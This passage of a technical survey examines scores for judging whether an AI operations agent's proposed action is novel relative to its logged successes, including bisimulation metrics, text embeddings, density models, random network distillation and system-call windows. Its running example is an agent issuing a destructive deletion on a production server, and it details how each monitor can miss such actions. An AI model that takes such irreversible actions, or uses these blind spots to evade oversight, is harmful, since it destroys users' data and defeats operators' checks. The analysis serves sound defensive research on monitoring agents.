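In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and these rewards can supply the weights. Two states are *bisimilar* if every available action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. *MICo* (2021) traces the idea to Park and Milner's work on computing processes in the early 1980s.

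Exact bisimilarity is too strict for most uses, because a tiny difference in one probability makes two states count as simply different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced it with a distance:

$$d(s,s') = \max_{a}\Big(c_R\,\big|r_s^a - r_{s'}^a\big| + c_T\,W_d\big(P_s^a, P_{s'}^a\big)\Big)$$

Here $r_s^a$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_s^a$ is the probability distribution over the next state. $W_d$ is the Kantorovich (or Wasserstein) distance between two such distributions. It is the smallest total found by multiplying each amount of probability moved by the distance $d$ it moves, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ weight the reward and next-state terms. A natural choice is $c_T = \gamma$ and $c_R = 1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which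 multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay.

The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, so we compute it by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

Take two states, H, in which the company's customer data is intact, and L, in which it is lost. The only action is to serve customers for a day, which earns 1 in H and 0 in L, and neither state ever changes. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

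$$d(H,L) = 0.1 \times |1-0| + 0.9 \times d(H,L)$$

Starting from zero, the distance goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1, which solves the equation.

We can add the deletions by treating the moment before each one as a state in which the only available action is to carry it out. Suppose every deletion earns the same immediate reward for freeing disk space. The distance between two deletions then depends only on the states they lead to, not on how the commands are worded. O leads to H and A leads to L, so the distance between O and A is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. B leads to H, so its distance from O is 0. If the script in B had a 1% chance of destroying the data, that distance would rise only to $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$.

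Ferns and colleagues also proved that, with these constants, the best long-run rewards available from two states differ by at most $d/c_R$. In the example, those rewards are 10 from H and 0 from L, and the bound is $1/0.1 = 10$. A small bisimulation distance therefore guarantees that two states have nearly the same best long-run reward, which no distance between command texts can guarantee.

Computing the distance requires knowing every reward and every transition probability. An operator who already knew that A leads to L would not need a metric to reject A. Even with a complete model, each round of the calculation has to find a lowest-cost transfer of probability for every action and every pair of states. The total work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by more than 16. Ferns and colleagues demonstrated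 the method on a 25-cell grid and noted that computing all the pairwise distances was not practical in general.

Later methods learn an approximation from experience, often by comparing states only under the agent's current way of acting, its *policy*. These methods run into difficulty when rewards are sparse, meaning that almost every step earns nothing. The distance between any two states can be at most

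$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\ \max_{s,s'}\big|r_s - r_{s'}\big|$$

where $r_s$ is the average reward the policy earns in state $s$. If every reward the agent has seen is zero, the bound is zero and all states look identical. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) shows that this collapse can hold back the agent's learning as well as spoil the metric. The 118 successful deletions have the same defect. If each of them earned the same reward, a metric learned only from them would have no reason to place A at any distance from O.

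In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the observed rewards with random draws around a predicted reward, and keeping the spread of those draws above a minimum. They prove that this stops the distances from all collapsing to zero on average. They also used the metric to reward an agent for reaching novel states, and report that the agent explored simulated robot tasks and mazes better than earlier methods.

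The random spread prevents the collapse, but it contains no information about which unseen state is a disaster. The predictor has to supply that by generalising from rewards already observed. A wrong prediction about A loses the customer data, whereas in a simulator it would only waste an attempt.

### What text embeddings keep and lose

Operators usually have plenty of text about their agents' actions and no model of the rewards, so a text embedding is the obvious tool. Embeddings preserve topic fairly well. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight general-purpose embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The models' scores correlated with those ratings at about 0.87 on average.

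The same models were much weaker on negation. Cao used a program to negate one sentence in each pair and checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the other sentence. It was closer to its negation in 23% of the pairs that people had rated almost equivalent and in 52% of those rated only roughly equivalent. In one model, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a similarity of 0.82 to a close paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation.

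Much of the lost information was still in the embeddings, but the standard way of comparing them gave it too little weight. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on a harder test of negations and opposites rose from 59% to 74%, where guessing would give 33%. When he learned the weights from the simpler negations instead, the models' agreement with the human ratings fell by about one point. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for models that match images with text. Adding "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction, but the ordinary similarity score did not capture this shift.

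Embeddings also seem to miss reversals partly because of how people edit. According to *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), a writer who reverses a decision usually changes a word or two and keeps the rest, while a writer who restates it replaces most of the words. In the paper's test material, the overlap with the original (shared words as a fraction of all the distinct words in both texts) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. The reversal appeared to move the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons that didn't control for this difference, but it moved the embedding more in 29 of the 36 comparisons with matched overlap.

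So embeddings can represent negation. But this is little help to an operator, because nobody matches real commands for word overlap. A is a small edit of the old command and B is a complete rewrite, and raw similarity does worst on that combination.

Negation may even be one of the easier changes to detect. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models in many languages on sentences with one small change of meaning. No model was perfect, but they handled negation best. They had more trouble when the change replaced a word with its opposite or with a more general word, or swapped who does what to whom.

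In an example from *Sentence Smith* (2025), "The snake bites the tiger" means the same as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", although the only word they share is "tiger". Swapping the animals in the first sentence gives "The tiger bites the snake", which has the same words but describes a different event. Similarly, the operations agent might be told to copy the test database over the production database, when every earlier instruction was to copy production over test. The new instruction contains the same words as the earlier ones, but following it would destroy the customers' data.

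Embedding models are even worse at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on matching questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with one of two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake or a 5% stake. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and was at chance for four-digit whole numbers.

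This test is harder than noticing a changed number, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15 and 5 is not. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to an operator's problem. They embedded 1,000 sentences about a shareholding, identical except for the number, which ran from 1 to 1,000, and compared each sentence with the next. Neighbouring numbers should be similar, but the sentences' similarity scores bunched near 1, while bare numbers were easier to tell apart. The surrounding words obscured the change in the number. An embedding might therefore barely separate "delete backups older than 30 days" from "delete backups older than 3 days".

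Some agent systems already use embeddings to decide what is familiar. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) classes tools as familiar or unfamiliar by the similarity of their embeddings, and supports the method with three examples. A pair of tools that share a subject but do different jobs (one extracts information, the other generates it) scores 0.56 and counts as unfamiliar, while pairs at 0.76 and 0.86 count as potentially familiar or familiar. These examples are thin support, and they all compare different tools, whereas in deletion A the tool is the same and only the argument has changed.

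An operator can avoid much of this by putting the server, the path and any numbers into separate fields that software compares exactly, and embedding only the free text of the request. The server would then make A stand out, whatever the rest of the command looked like. B's unusual wording would matter less, but its script would still look like a new tool unless the description also included what the script does.

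## Distance and density scores for a single action

Once software has turned each action into a list of numbers, it can use several standard scores to compare a new action with the record. Distance scores measure how far the action lies from past successes, and density scores estimate how common similar actions are in the record. Researchers developed most of these scores before 2025 for image classifiers and for programs that play games or control simulated robots. Nearly all the evidence below comes from those settings, not from logs of language-model agents.

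### Distance to the nearest successes

The simplest score is the distance from the new action's embedding to its close neighbours among the embeddings of past successes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) gives a version that later work has taken up. It scales every embedding to length 1, sorts the stored embeddings by their distance from the new one, and returns the distance to the $k$th nearest:

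$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z^*$ is the new action's embedding and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$th-nearest neighbour. Because every embedding has length 1, the distance between the two is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The wording distances in the running example, 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B, would correspond to cosines of 0.995 and 0.755.

With $k = 1$, a single odd entry in the log makes everything near it look familiar. A larger $k$ protects against this, but it makes rare kinds of action look new every time. Suppose the agent has renewed a security certificate four times and $k = 5$. The next renewal has four neighbours at a distance of perhaps 0.05, but the fifth has to be some other kind of action, perhaps 0.8 away, so the score is 0.8. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), a paper on finding unfamiliar regions in images, instead averages the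 distances to the $k$ closest neighbours, which would give the renewal a score of 0.2.

The method makes no assumption about how the successes are distributed, and existing software can search billions of stored images in milliseconds. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses it and sets the cut-off from the neighbour distances within the reference data.

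No choice of $k$ fixes the score for A. The log contains 118 successful deletions with almost the same command, so A's first, fifth and fiftieth neighbours are all about 0.1 away. (Whether distance between a model's features is the right thing to measure at all is a question for the section on uncertainty.)

### Correcting for spread and correlation

Straight-line distance treats a change of a given size the same in every direction, even if the record varies a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

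$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the new action, and $\mu$ is the average of the corresponding lists for past successes. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each number and how each pair of numbers varies together. If the list has only one number, the formula gives its distance from the average in standard deviations.

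Suppose we describe each deleted folder by its size, which averages 10 GB with a standard deviation of 2 GB, and its number of files, which averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000. Large folders usually hold more files, so the two have a correlation of 0.9. If a new folder is $u$ standard deviations from the average in size and $v$ in number of files, then

$$d_M^2 = \frac{u^2 - 2(0.9)uv + v^2}{1 - 0.9^2}$$

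A folder of 12 GB with 24,000 files has $u = v = 1$ and a distance of 1.03, while one of 12 GB with 16,000 files has $u = 1$, $v = -1$ and a distance of 4.47. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second departs from the usual pattern, in which larger folders hold more files.

The formula works well only if the successes form one roughly oval cloud. If half the logged folders were about 1 GB and the other half about 100 GB, a 50.5 GB folder would sit at the average and score zero, although the agent has never deleted a folder close to that size. The nearest-neighbour score would do better here, because the closest logged folder is nearly 50 GB away. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts that score with earlier *parametric* distances, which fit a fixed shape, such as an oval, to the data.

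The distance also requires the inverse of $\Sigma$, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* warns that calculating it can be numerically unstable. For a small record, the inverse may not exist. For example, if an embedding has 768 numbers, 118 successes can vary in at most 117 directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each variance, but the distance then depends almost entirely on that constant in directions where the record never varied.

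If the server and the command each have their own field, A and B both get very large distances, because all 118 successes shared one server and one command. The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to fields that stayed constant in the record, whether or not they affect the outcome.

### Weighting past outcomes by similarity

These distances use outcomes only to decide which actions to compare with. An operator can combine closeness with success by letting each past action count as a fraction of a trial. Let $w_i$ be the similarity of past action $i$ to the new one, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The estimated success rate is

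$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_i w_i y_i}{2 + \sum_i w_i}$$

The 1 and the 2 come from a *uniform prior*, which treats every success rate as equally likely before any evidence. This prior has the same effect as the imaginary success and imaginary failure used for smoothing earlier.

Suppose five past actions have weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05, and only the third failed. The successes add up to 1.85 and all five weights to 2.45, so

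$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + 1.85}{2 + 2.45} = \frac{2.85}{4.45} \approx 64\%$$

If distance is 1 minus similarity, a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is 0.1 here, whether the third action failed or succeeded. The weighted estimate would be 78% if that action had succeeded, so the failure lowers it by more than 13 points.

The five actions supply only 2.45 trials' worth of evidence, and the estimate of 64% has a standard deviation of about 21 points. The operator should therefore look at the sum of the weights as well as the estimate. With no similar actions, the formula gives the prior estimate of 50%.

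Small weights can add up to a misleading total. Suppose the agent proposes something unlike anything in its log, and each of the 380 logged actions other than deletions gets a weight of 0.05. If all of them succeeded, together they count as 19 successes, and the estimate is 20/21, or 95%. Setting weights below some minimum to zero would prevent this.

Large weights based on surface similarity are harder to deal with. If similar wording gives each of the 120 test-server deletions a weight of 0.9 for A, the estimate for A is 107.2/110, or 97.5%, which is the same to one decimal place as the smoothed estimate for another deletion on the test server.

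### Density models and house numbers

A *density model* estimates how densely the recorded cases cluster around any point $x$. Its novelty score is $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the estimated density (often called the *likelihood*), so actions in sparse regions get high scores. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using such a model to decide when not to trust a neural network's predictions.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a serious problem with this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes an image's exact density, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They then gave it pictures of house numbers from SVHN and expected lower densities.

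The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 pictures that Glow had not seen averaged 3.46, but pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model's density for a typical picture of a house number was therefore about $2^{3300}$ times its density for a typical picture of the kind it had learned from.

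The same thing happened when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits (2.96 for new clothing, 1.83 for digits). Two other types of density model showed the same pattern on both pairs. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher density throughout. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to animals and vehicles. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest densities, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

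Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the other pictures, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. A simple model shows why this raises the density. Suppose each dimension of the training data follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this perfectly. For data with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the average log density per dimension is

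$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \tfrac{s^2}{2}$$

Under a standard Gaussian model, the average log-density per dimension is −1.42 for data like the training data and −1.04 for foreign data with the same mean and a quarter of the variance. The foreign data score higher because they lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Over 3,072 dimensions, the small difference in each adds up to more than 1,100 nats.

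Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation for a simplified version of Glow that predicts the higher density for house numbers whatever the model's parameters. They acknowledge that the approximation is crude, but they also tested the explanation by fading pictures towards middle grey, which reduces their variation. The densities rose as predicted.

### Typical and simple cases

In the bell-curve model, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost no data lie there. With 3,072 dimensions, a random case from the training distribution is about 55 ± 0.7 units from the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this mismatch causes the paradox. Familiar cases belong to a *typical set*, which may not include the places of highest density. Their test therefore compares a case's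 density with the densities the model usually produces, and flags unusually high values as well as unusually low ones. It detected the foreign data in several of the difficult pairs, but not all.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports that foreign data get a higher likelihood particularly when they are simpler than the training data. This fits the greying experiment, since a faded picture is simpler and less varied.

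The link with simplicity is worrying because a destructive command can be simpler than a safe one. Suppose each of the 120 logged deletions named one dated folder, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible dates. A command that leaves out the date and deletes the whole backup directory does not appear in the log, but smoothing gives it a probability of 1 in 122. Each dated command has a probability of about 1 in 368, so the model assigns deleting every backup about three times the probability of any particular dated deletion.

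A typicality test would flag this command because its probability differs from those of the routine commands. But the test would pass any strange command whose probability happened to be close to 1 in 368.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

Building a better density model is a natural response to the paradox, but it may not be enough. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even without estimation error, density values carry less information than people had assumed, because they change when we describe the same data on a different scale. Their argument contradicts *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019), which collects several early reports of the paradox but still assumes that a good approximation of the true distribution would give foreign data a low likelihood.

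Suppose we know for certain that the sizes of expired folders are spread evenly between 1 GB and 100 GB. The density is then 1/99 at every size, and no folder is more unusual than another. If we describe the same folders by the natural logarithm of their size, $y = \ln x$, the density becomes

$$p(y) = p(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right| = \frac{x}{99}$$

On this scale, a 100 GB folder has 100 times the density of a 1 GB folder, so a rule that flags low densities would pick out the small folders. Both densities are correct. Describing each folder by the share of folders smaller than it would make every density equal, whatever the original distribution.

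Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection by likelihood depends on strong assumptions that people usually leave unstated, and that reliable detection requires stating them. An operator therefore faces the problem of choosing a description again, because a low density shows only that an action is unusual on the scale the operator chose.

The argument applies to continuous quantities, such as sizes and embeddings. The probability of an exact command stays the same if we rewrite every command in another notation, but it changes if we group commands into kinds.

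A ratio of two densities at the same point also avoids the difficulty, because the stretching factor $|dx/dy|$ appears in both and cancels. An operator could divide the density of past successes by the density of some wider set of actions, but someone would have to choose that set.

### Pseudo-counts

Counting how often an action has occurred works only if exactly the same action recurs. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) instead derives a count from a density model, even for cases absent from the model's training data. The method compares the model's probability $\rho$ for a case with the probability $\rho'$ it would assign after one more observation of that case.

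If these probabilities came from ordinary counting, with $N$ occurrences of the case among $n$ observations, they would be

$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

Solving the two equations for $N$ gives the *pseudo-count*:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If "delete a folder" is one kind of action and accounts for 120 of 500 entries, then $\rho = 120/500$ and $\rho' = 121/501$, and the formula returns 120. Suppose a model that generalises from wording gives A a probability of 0.02, rising to 0.02196 after one observation of A. A's pseudo-count is 10, although the agent has never done anything like it on a production server. A cautious operator might reject an action with a count of zero but accept one with a count of 10.

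In games, this kind of generalisation is the purpose of the method. A program that learns by exploring gets extra reward for reaching states with a low pseudo-count. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual reward as $1/\sqrt{\hat{N}}$, which is 0.32 for a pseudo-count of 10 and 0.09 for a pseudo-count of 120.

Pseudo-counts work only if the density model is *learning-positive*, which means that seeing a case again never lowers its probability. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model's rate of learning must fall over time. Suppose instead that each observation moves the probability 1% of the remaining way towards 1, however much the model has already seen. The formula then reduces to $\hat{N} = 99\rho$, so no pseudo-count can exceed 99. Under suitable conditions, pseudo-counts grow roughly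 in line with real counts, according to *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

When both probabilities are small, a simpler formula is close enough:

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{1}{\rho'/\rho - 1}$$

This uses only the ratio of two densities at the same point, so a change of scale does not affect it. That avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, but the count still depends on what the density model treats as the same kind of thing. It also ignores outcomes, so an operator would have to train the model on successes only or keep separate counts for failures.

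### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) measures familiarity without estimating a density. The method starts with a neural network whose weights are random and never change, called the *target*. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the cases in the record. The novelty of a new case is the predictor's error:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\lVert f_{\text{target}}(x) - f_{\text{predictor}}(x) \rVert^2$$

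where $m$ is the number of values the networks output. The target's outputs have no meaning, but the predictor can learn them only from examples. Its error should therefore be small for cases like those in the record and larger elsewhere.

The 2018 paper illustrates this with handwritten digits. A predictor learned from a fixed number of images, some of zeros and the rest of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images rose.

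A predictor meant to measure distance from demonstrated success should learn only from successes. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) does something close to this by training its predictor only on an expert's transitions, each a state paired with the one that followed. A large prediction error then indicates a departure from expert behaviour. With transitions as input, A could stand out, but only if the operator could predict its effect.

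The score is hard to interpret because, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out, it is a distance without a fixed scale, and nothing specifies how quickly it should fall as a case recurs. An operator cannot read an error of 0.3 as "seen about ten times". The 2018 paper also raises the more basic objection that a sufficiently powerful predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, which would make every case look familiar.

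### Penalties for actions the data do not cover

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent from a fixed log, without letting it try anything out. The agent learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a logged action that earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, a standard method moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

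where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible next action, including those that never appear in the log. The estimates for those actions are guesses, and taking the maximum favours guesses that are too high. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a disappointing reward and correct its estimate. Offline, the error remains and spreads to earlier states.

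Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, propose to subtract a novelty score $b$ from the value of each next action:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[\,Q(s', a') - b(s', a')\,\big]$$

Game-playing programs add novelty scores to the reward to encourage exploration, but here the same kind of score is used to discourage it. Subtracting the score from $r$ would have almost no effect, because $r$ is the reward for a logged action, whose novelty is close to zero.

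Suppose that in state $s'$ a logged action has an estimated value of 5 and a penalty of 0.1, while an unlogged one has an estimated value of 9 and a penalty of 6. Without penalties, the agent would use the unlogged action, even though its estimate is doubtful. Subtracting the penalties gives 4.9 for the logged action and 3 for the unlogged one, so the agent uses the logged action.

### Can random network distillation recognise unseen actions?

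The penalty helps only if the score separates logged actions from others. Rezaeifar and colleagues tested random network distillation on a log from a simulated walking robot. They compared its scores for logged actions with its scores for random actions, logged actions moved to other states, and logged actions with added noise. The scores overlapped so much that the researchers judged the method unable to distinguish logged actions from the others well enough.

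They instead used an autoencoder, which compresses an action and then tries to reconstruct it, and took the reconstruction error as the penalty. This separated the groups better. The resulting agent averaged 50.3 on locomotion tasks and 42.6 on simulated-hand tasks, compared with 52.3 and 40.3 for CQL, a leading offline method at the time.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the main test and, unlike the earlier paper, found that random network distillation separated logged actions from random and noisy ones about as well as a group of 25 trained networks. The only relevant difference they found in the published code was that the earlier predictor had two fewer layers than its target, which could have left it unable to learn the target even on logged actions. They could not confirm that this caused the different result because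 the earlier paper does not list the settings used for its final results.

Despite the good separation, when Nikulin and colleagues used the score as a penalty in the simplest way, their agent did worse than CQL. The agent improves its actions by following the slope of the penalty towards lower values, and in a small example that slope was so noisy that it pointed the right way only near the lowest point. They smoothed the slope by letting the state rescale and shift the values inside the target network. The improved agent averaged 85.2 on locomotion tasks, compared with 73.6 for CQL. It matched EDAC, which can need up to 50 networks to estimate values.

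The 2023 result counters the claim that the method cannot recognise unseen actions at all. However, both groups judged the separation between seen and unseen actions by looking at plots, and the unseen actions were random, noisy or shuffled. Neither test covers whether the score can detect an action that is close to logged actions but has a different effect, which an operator needs to know.

### What later work found

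Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, found that the scores matched visit counts poorly, even after long training. Their method uses many random targets. Each time a case appears, the predictor learns from one target picked at random, so after $n$ appearances its best output is the average of $n$ random picks. Suppose the targets' outputs for the case have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ picks has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so its expected square is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Software can compute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ directly from the targets and then estimate $1/n$ from the predictor's output $f$:

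$$\frac{1}{n} \approx \frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This lets us interpret the score in terms of counts, although the estimate is very noisy when $n$ is small. In the experiment, the mismatch between the scores and the ideal $1/\sqrt{n}$ fell from 0.095 to 0.048 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, explain what the original score measures in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks of the same design. The expected error equals, up to a constant factor, the variance among the predictions of many networks trained on the same data from different random starts. This gives the method a better theoretical basis, but it also implies a weakness, because the score will be low in any gap in the data that all those networks fill in the same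 way.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrate such a failure in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*. They trained a predictor on points arranged in a ring. The empty middle was far from every training point, but its scores were as low as those on the ring. The predictor had copied the target across the middle too, which partly confirms the 2018 worry about predictors that copy the target.

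Their explanation is that a predictor learns some patterns easily and uses them to fill gaps. The target normally has the same design, so it varies mostly in those easy patterns too, and the predictor guesses its values correctly where there are no data. They replace the target network with random waves:

$$f(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos(\omega^\top x + b)$$

where $\omega$ sets a wave's direction and frequency and $b$ shifts it. A *bandwidth* $\alpha$ controls how quickly the waves vary. In the version they mainly use, the correlation between target values at two points a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/2\alpha^2}$. That is 0.61 when $d = \alpha$ but only 0.01 when $d = 3\alpha$, so nearby data reveal little about the target's value at a point that far away.

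The table gives average scores on a standard set of offline tasks, where 0 is roughly a random agent and 100 an expert. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze.

| Method | Reported by | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Nikulin and colleagues | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| Random network distillation | Nikulin and colleagues | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| Random network distillation | Jeong and colleagues | 82.5 | 61.0 |
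| Many random targets | Jeong and colleagues | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| Random waves as target | Jeong and colleagues | 87.8 | 76.6 |

Random waves have the best locomotion average. On AntMaze, their score only equals the one that Nikulin and colleagues reported in 2023 for ordinary random network distillation. The apparent gain of more than 15 points over the ordinary method comes from using a lower baseline, which Jeong and colleagues took from earlier papers. The number of runs also differs between the two evaluations, so the gain is weak evidence. Jeong and colleagues also chose the bandwidth and penalty strength separately for each dataset. These scores measure how well an agent performs with the penalty, which is only indirect evidence that the penalty detects novelty.

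A sharper target can make a familiar input look novel when the input contains random detail. Suppose two observations of the same state differ only in ten irrelevant numbers, each with random noise whose standard deviation equals the bandwidth. By Jeong and colleagues' formula, the average correlation between their target values is $3^{-5}$, or about 0.004, so the values are almost unrelated. Timestamps and request numbers could make a routine deletion by the operations agent look novel in this way. Increasing the bandwidth reduces the problem but may also hide differences that matter. Jeong and colleagues suggest separate bandwidths for relevant and irrelevant features, but somebody has to know which features are relevant.

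## New sequences and combinations of familiar steps

The distance and density scores above are calculated for one action at a time, so they can miss a new sequence of familiar steps. Suppose the operations agent normally copies a folder, verifies the copy and then deletes the original. If it deletes the original before verifying the copy, every step is still familiar, but a bad copy now means lost data. A single command can also combine familiar parts in a new way. If the agent has often deleted folders on the test server and read logs on the production server, deletion A is new only because it combines deleting with the production server.

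### Windows of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) measured the novelty of sequences to detect break-ins on computers running the Unix operating system. A Unix program opens files, reads them and starts other programs through requests called *system calls*. The researchers recorded the calls a program made in normal use, then searched later runs for short patterns missing from the recordings.

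The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and how far apart they were. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, switched to *windows*, fixed-length runs of consecutive calls. Windows are stricter because a record of pairs accepts any new window whose pairs have each appeared in some earlier window.

The same method works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose every logged run of the operations agent makes six calls in the same order: list, inspect, copy, verify, delete and report. The new run swaps verify and delete. Sliding a three-call window along each run, one call at a time, gives four windows per run.

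| Calls | Logged run | New run | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | list, inspect, copy | list, inspect, copy | Yes |
| 2–4 | inspect, copy, verify | inspect, copy, delete | No |
| 3–5 | copy, verify, delete | copy, delete, verify | No |
| 4–6 | verify, delete, report | delete, verify, report | No |

Three of the four windows (75%) are new, although all six calls have appeared before. Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured each new window's distance from the closest stored one by counting the positions in which they differ. The window "inspect, copy, delete" differs from a stored window in one position, and the other two new windows differ from every stored window in at least two.

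A window of one call would reveal nothing new here. Longer windows detect more but need more storage and computation. Hofmeyr and colleagues found that detection changed little beyond a window of about six calls, and chose ten to leave a margin.

The 1996 experiments focused on sendmail, a program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages to cover as many normal variations as they could, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six, the record contained only about 1,500 pairs, almost all of which appeared in the first 3,000 calls.

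When the researchers compared other ordinary programs with this record, about 5% to 32% of the pairs were new. For break-ins and failed attempts, 0.3% to 4.2% were new. A web server doing its normal job was therefore further from the record than any of the attacks, so the share of new pairs is a poor guide to harm. These experiments also could not measure false alarms, because the record already included every normal variation the researchers tried.

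A new pattern may be legitimate. Hofmeyr and colleagues give the example of a program that runs out of disk space and executes error-handling code it has never run before. Nobody is attacking the program, but the researchers would still want an alert because the condition indicates a problem.

Both versions ignore the arguments of each call. Deletion A uses the same calls as the old deletions with one argument changed, so none of its windows are new. Deletion B runs a script that is not in the log, so it triggers an alert. Someone can also compose a harmful sequence to look normal, so a run with no new windows may still be harmful.

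### Atom and compound divergence

Windows only capture steps close together in time. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a more general method that separates the novelty of the parts (*atoms*) from the novelty of their combinations (*compounds*). In one example, a model learns from the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is then asked whether Nolan directed Goldfinger. The test question combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

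The method compares two sets of cases, such as training data and test data. Let $p_k$ be the share of atom or compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The atom divergence and the compound divergence are

$$D_A = 1 - \sum_{k \in \text{atoms}} p_k^{0.5}\, q_k^{0.5}, \qquad D_C = 1 - \sum_{k \in \text{compounds}} p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}$$

Both run from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

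Suppose half of the agent's record is deletions on the test server and the other half is log reads on the production server. Its new work is half deletions on the production server and half log reads on the test server. Each of the four atoms (delete, read, test, production) makes up a quarter of both sets, so $D_A = 0$. No compound appears in both sets, so $D_C = 1$.

The exponents differ because Keysers and colleagues cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often it occurs. If production deletions made up 1% of the record and all of the new work, the compound divergence would be $1 - 0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.37$. With exponents of 0.5, it would be 0.90. An operator might prefer the higher figure, since five production deletions in a record of 500 are little evidence.

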